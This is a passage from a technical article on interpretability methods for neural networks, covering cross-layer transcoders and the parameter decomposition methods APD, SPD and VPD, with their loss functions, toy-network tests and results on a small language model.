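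Researchers could also penalize large differences in the number of active latents between layers. The team warns that this could force a CLT to learn spurious latents for layers that do very little. Zhuo and colleagues tested the extreme case, a CLT with exactly ten active latents at every layer. It left 27.6 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.1 percent when the layers shared the same total budget, and its replacement score fell from 0.617 to 0.577. This is a modest loss, and a lower replacement score doesn't mean the equal version was less faithful.

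The most direct fix would reward latents for following the activity of real neurons at each layer. Results from single-layer transcoders suggest this is feasible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized encoders along neuron directions, the share of latents whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner.

But neurons may be the wrong units for some features. In the same study, three neurons that respond to several unrelated things helped Gemma 3 4B translate the Russian word for "red", while two transcoder latents each combined a few neurons and responded only to "red". A reward for matching single neurons could discourage such latents, and would be even more likely to discourage latents for features spread over neurons in several layers.

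Until a fix works, the team recommends checking individual circuits by cutting the link between layers. In the MIT License example, this would mean removing the verb-list signal from the input to the later MLPs while leaving it in the residual stream for the final prediction. If those MLPs then stopped promoting "sell", the model would be using an intermediate step that the CLT left out.

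## Decomposing weights instead of activations

Cutting the link between two layers tests one circuit at a time. A more radical approach is to decompose the model's weights. Dictionaries describe activations, which are the results of the computation that the weights perform. A set of weights can also span any number of layers. If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in a few neurons at each of five layers, one set of weight values across those layers may hold only this fact.

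Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned this idea into a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD).

### Components that add up to the weights

Let $\theta^*$ be all the weights of a network, written as one long vector. APD looks for vectors $P_1, \dots, P_C$ of the same length that add up to it. Each is a parameter component, a complete set of weights for the network in which most entries may be zero. The first loss enforces the sum:

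$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \Big\|\theta^* - \sum_c P_c\Big\|^2 .$$

The second loss rewards components of which only a few are needed on any input. APD estimates how much component $c$ matters for input $x$ from the gradients of the network's $d$ outputs:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x\,|\,\theta^*)\cdot P_c\big)^2}.$$

It then keeps only the $k$ components with the largest estimates and runs the network with their sum, $\kappa(x)$, as its weights. The loss is the difference $D$ between the two outputs:

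$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f(x\,|\,\theta^*),\, f(x\,|\,\kappa(x))\big).$$

The third loss keeps each component simple. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction, and it has one nonzero singular value. APD penalizes the singular values $\lambda$ of the active components' matrices at every layer $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{\ell,m}|\lambda_{c,\ell,m}|^p .$$

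With a small $p$, this roughly counts the nonzero singular values, so it favors components of low rank.

This count rises when a mechanism is spread over more layers. A mechanism in one MLP might need one rank-one matrix to feed the neurons and another to write out their result, for a total rank of 2. Splitting the same mechanism between two MLPs raises the total to 4. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that APD may therefore struggle more with components that cover more layers, even though it is meant to find them.

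### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Their main test of cross-layer mechanisms is a small network trained to compute

$$y_i = x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$$

for each of 100 inputs. The inputs lie between −1 and 1, and each is active about 1 percent of the time. The residual stream has 1,000 dimensions and already carries $x_i$ to the output, so the network's two MLPs only have to add $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. They have 25 neurons each, half as many neurons as functions. The trained network computes each function with several neurons from both MLPs, much like the network with ANDs scattered over its layers.

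The team gave APD 200 components, expecting about half to go unused. To check the result, they multiplied how strongly each neuron reads input $i$ by how strongly it writes to output $i$. The resulting profiles of individual components included neurons in both MLPs and closely matched the network's own profiles for individual inputs. Removing half of the components did little harm as long as the components for the active inputs stayed.

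The match was less clean than in a version with a single MLP. More components handled two inputs, and some inputs needed several components. Braun and colleagues allowed an average of 1.28 active components per example, although only about one input is active. Lowering the average to 1 left fewer functions split between components but produced more components that combined two functions. Limiting every component to rank one at each layer almost eliminated both problems.

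Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the two MLPs work in parallel. This network reads output $i$ along the same direction in which input $i$ enters the stream. If $x_i = 1$ and MLP 1 adds 0.3 for output $i$, MLP 2 reads 1.3, unless its neurons have learned to avoid this. So MLP 2 could be partly amplifying what MLP 1 added. The component would contain neurons from both MLPs whether or not this happens, and the team did not cut the link between them to check.

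It is also unclear what the network is computing. In theory, a network can compute more functions than it has neurons if its inputs are sparse, as with the ANDs. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network depends less on sparsity than this theory predicts, but they couldn't settle the question, so they gave what it does a separate name, "compressed computation". They chose the unusually wide residual stream because the trained network then did better than a simple solution that gives each of 50 inputs its own neuron and ignores the rest. Success on this network is therefore weak evidence that APD would find cross-layer superposition in a language model.

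A second network avoids this doubt because the team built it by hand. It computes four trigonometric functions, each with its own ten neurons, typically spread over two MLPs. APD recovered the four functions approximately, but put some output weights in the wrong component. The published result was also cherry-picked from many runs, since small changes in the settings led to very different components. Braun and colleagues suggest that the bias against spanning layers may have caused some of the misplaced weights.

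### Rank-one pieces and random masks

APD is too expensive for large models because every component has as many entries as the whole network. It also requires researchers to choose $k$ in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

$$W^\ell \approx \sum_c U^\ell_c (V^\ell_c)^\top .$$

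A matrix that connects 768 dimensions to 3,072 neurons has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece of it takes 3,840 numbers to store. The decomposition can have more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, so the pieces can represent mechanisms in superposition.

A small learned function predicts the causal importance $g$ of each piece on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training then multiplies each piece by a random number $m$ between $g$ and 1 and compares the network's output with the original:

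$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 D\big(f(x\,|\,W'),\, f(x\,|\,W)\big) + \beta_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3\sum_{\ell,c}|g^\ell_c|^p .$$

Here $W'$ stands for the randomly scaled weights. The layerwise term makes the same comparison but scales the pieces of only one matrix at a time. The last term pushes the importance of every piece toward zero.

Random scaling detects pieces that cancel each other. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant in a simpler test. Scaling them by 0.2 and 0.9 makes their total contribution $1 - 4.5 = -3.5$ instead of 0, which changes the output.

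SPD found a component for each of the 100 functions in the two-MLP network, again with neurons in both layers. It also worked on a network that spreads 51 neurons over three MLPs to compute 102 functions, where APD had struggled. But each piece SPD learns belongs to a single weight matrix, so researchers have to group pieces to get a component that spans layers. They already knew the right grouping for these networks, so the experiments didn't test whether a method could discover it.

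SPD and APD also decomposed the matrices that write the neurons' results back to the stream differently. In the single-MLP version, APD had split this matrix into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found one component of rank 50 that is active for every function. Bushnaq and colleagues think the APD result was wrong because $k$ was poorly chosen. But they had originally considered both answers possible, so this network is a poor test of whether a method finds the correct decomposition.

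### A four-layer language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their version, VPD, adds an adversary to the random masks. The adversary searches for the scaling of supposedly unimportant pieces that most changes the model's output, and training then reduces that change. VPD also penalizes pieces that are important too often, because a single rank-one piece can combine two unrelated mechanisms.

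The team decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the model's attention and MLP layers, allowing up to 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces in place. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted equally well.

| Pieces in place | Cross entropy | Equivalent share of training compute |
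|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important pieces scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

VPD also seems to avoid splitting one mechanism into ever narrower versions. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. In contrast, the number of latents in use in PLTs and CLTs grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

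For the same number of active units, VPD harmed the model's predictions less than transcoders trained in the usual way. Training the transcoders on the model's final output, as VPD is trained, removed this advantage. However, those transcoders worked well only under the conditions of their training. PLTs that read only clean activations in training raised cross entropy by as little as 0.18 when tested the same way, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they read activations already altered by earlier PLTs. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting.

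However, VPD used far more training data than the transcoders. The batch sizes and step counts imply that VPD processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model had trained on, while the transcoders processed 500 million.

VPD also needs a large network to predict which pieces are important. This network is a transformer with, by its published dimensions, about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Applying VPD to a new model usually means adjusting six settings, three of which need extensive tuning.

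VPD is also less stable than normally trained transcoders across runs with different seeds. The directions that its pieces read and write had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with their closest match in another run, compared with 0.81 for PLTs and 0.61 for CLTs. The team is unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

A post announcing the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". This is still a forecast, because the published evidence comes from a model hundreds of times smaller than the largest ones for which open CLTs or crosscoders would be useful in practice.

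### Joining pieces across layers

VPD forms components that span layers by grouping pieces that tend to be important on the same tokens. It merges two groups if this shortens a combined description of which components are active and how complex they are. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared several ways of measuring which pieces belong together. Joint activity recovered the known groups in the small networks better than a measure based on output gradients, which he had predicted would work best.

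Like matching latents, this method relies on joint activity, which can't separate two steps that always occur together, so it could group them as one component. It also compares importance only at the same token position, so it misses mechanisms whose parts act at different positions.

Bushnaq and colleagues rarely grouped pieces into larger components, since most single pieces were already interpretable. In one example, the model is given the prompt "< u , v" and predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. One component combines a piece from the attention weights of layer 1 with two from those of layer 2. All three are important mainly on opening angle brackets, and they help move information about the bracket to later tokens.

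On the same prompt, layers work partly in series. An MLP piece in layer 2 promotes the closing bracket directly and also feeds layer-3 pieces that promote it. Removing the layer-2 piece lowers the bracket's probability to 0.243, removing a related layer-3 piece lowers it to 0.158, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. These numbers don't measure how much of the layer-2 piece's effect passes through layer 3, because removing the piece also removes its direct effect on the output.

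### What a weight component guarantees

A CLT latent isn't tied to the weights that produced the outputs it predicts, so it can skip a step that the model takes. Weight components are more constrained because any selection of them is still a set of weights for the original architecture, in which every MLP receives its own input and applies its own nonlinearity. For each matrix, VPD adds a remainder containing whatever its components leave out, so the total exactly equals the original weights.

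The hand-built network for (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) shows the difference. No one appears to have tried parameter decomposition on it, but we can work out what the method requires. When the expression is true, the neuron in MLP 2 outputs 1. Without its input weights, it would output $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, so at least one piece of MLP 2 must count as important.

A decomposition could contain a false shortcut, such as a piece in MLP 1 that writes the final answer directly. But the pieces have to add up to the original weights, so a second piece would have to cancel the first. Scaling the two by different random amounts would change the output and reveal the shortcut.

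Components can sum to the model's weights without describing how the model works. For example, a decomposition could have one component per training example, each reproducing the model's output on that example, plus a leftover component that makes the sum correct. This would be a lookup table. Testing the decomposition with random and adversarial masks rules this out, because the components would interfere with each other whenever several were present.

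In practice, the guarantee is limited to the masks that the decomposition can be trained to withstand. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83. It rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, because an adversary can also add up many tiny, harmless interactions until they change the output, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

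The bracket prompt shows how weaker tests can mislead. The smallest set the team found that could produce the closing bracket by itself had 14 pieces, but under adversarial masks the same prediction required 158. Removing the layer-1 attention outputs from the larger set left the probability of the bracket near 1 when only the selected pieces were present, but lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial masks. Removing them from the original model lowered it to 0.015.

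Even the larger graph doesn't fully explain the prediction, because nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Its arrows estimate how strongly one piece influences another, but they don't show how a neuron's nonlinearity combines several pieces.
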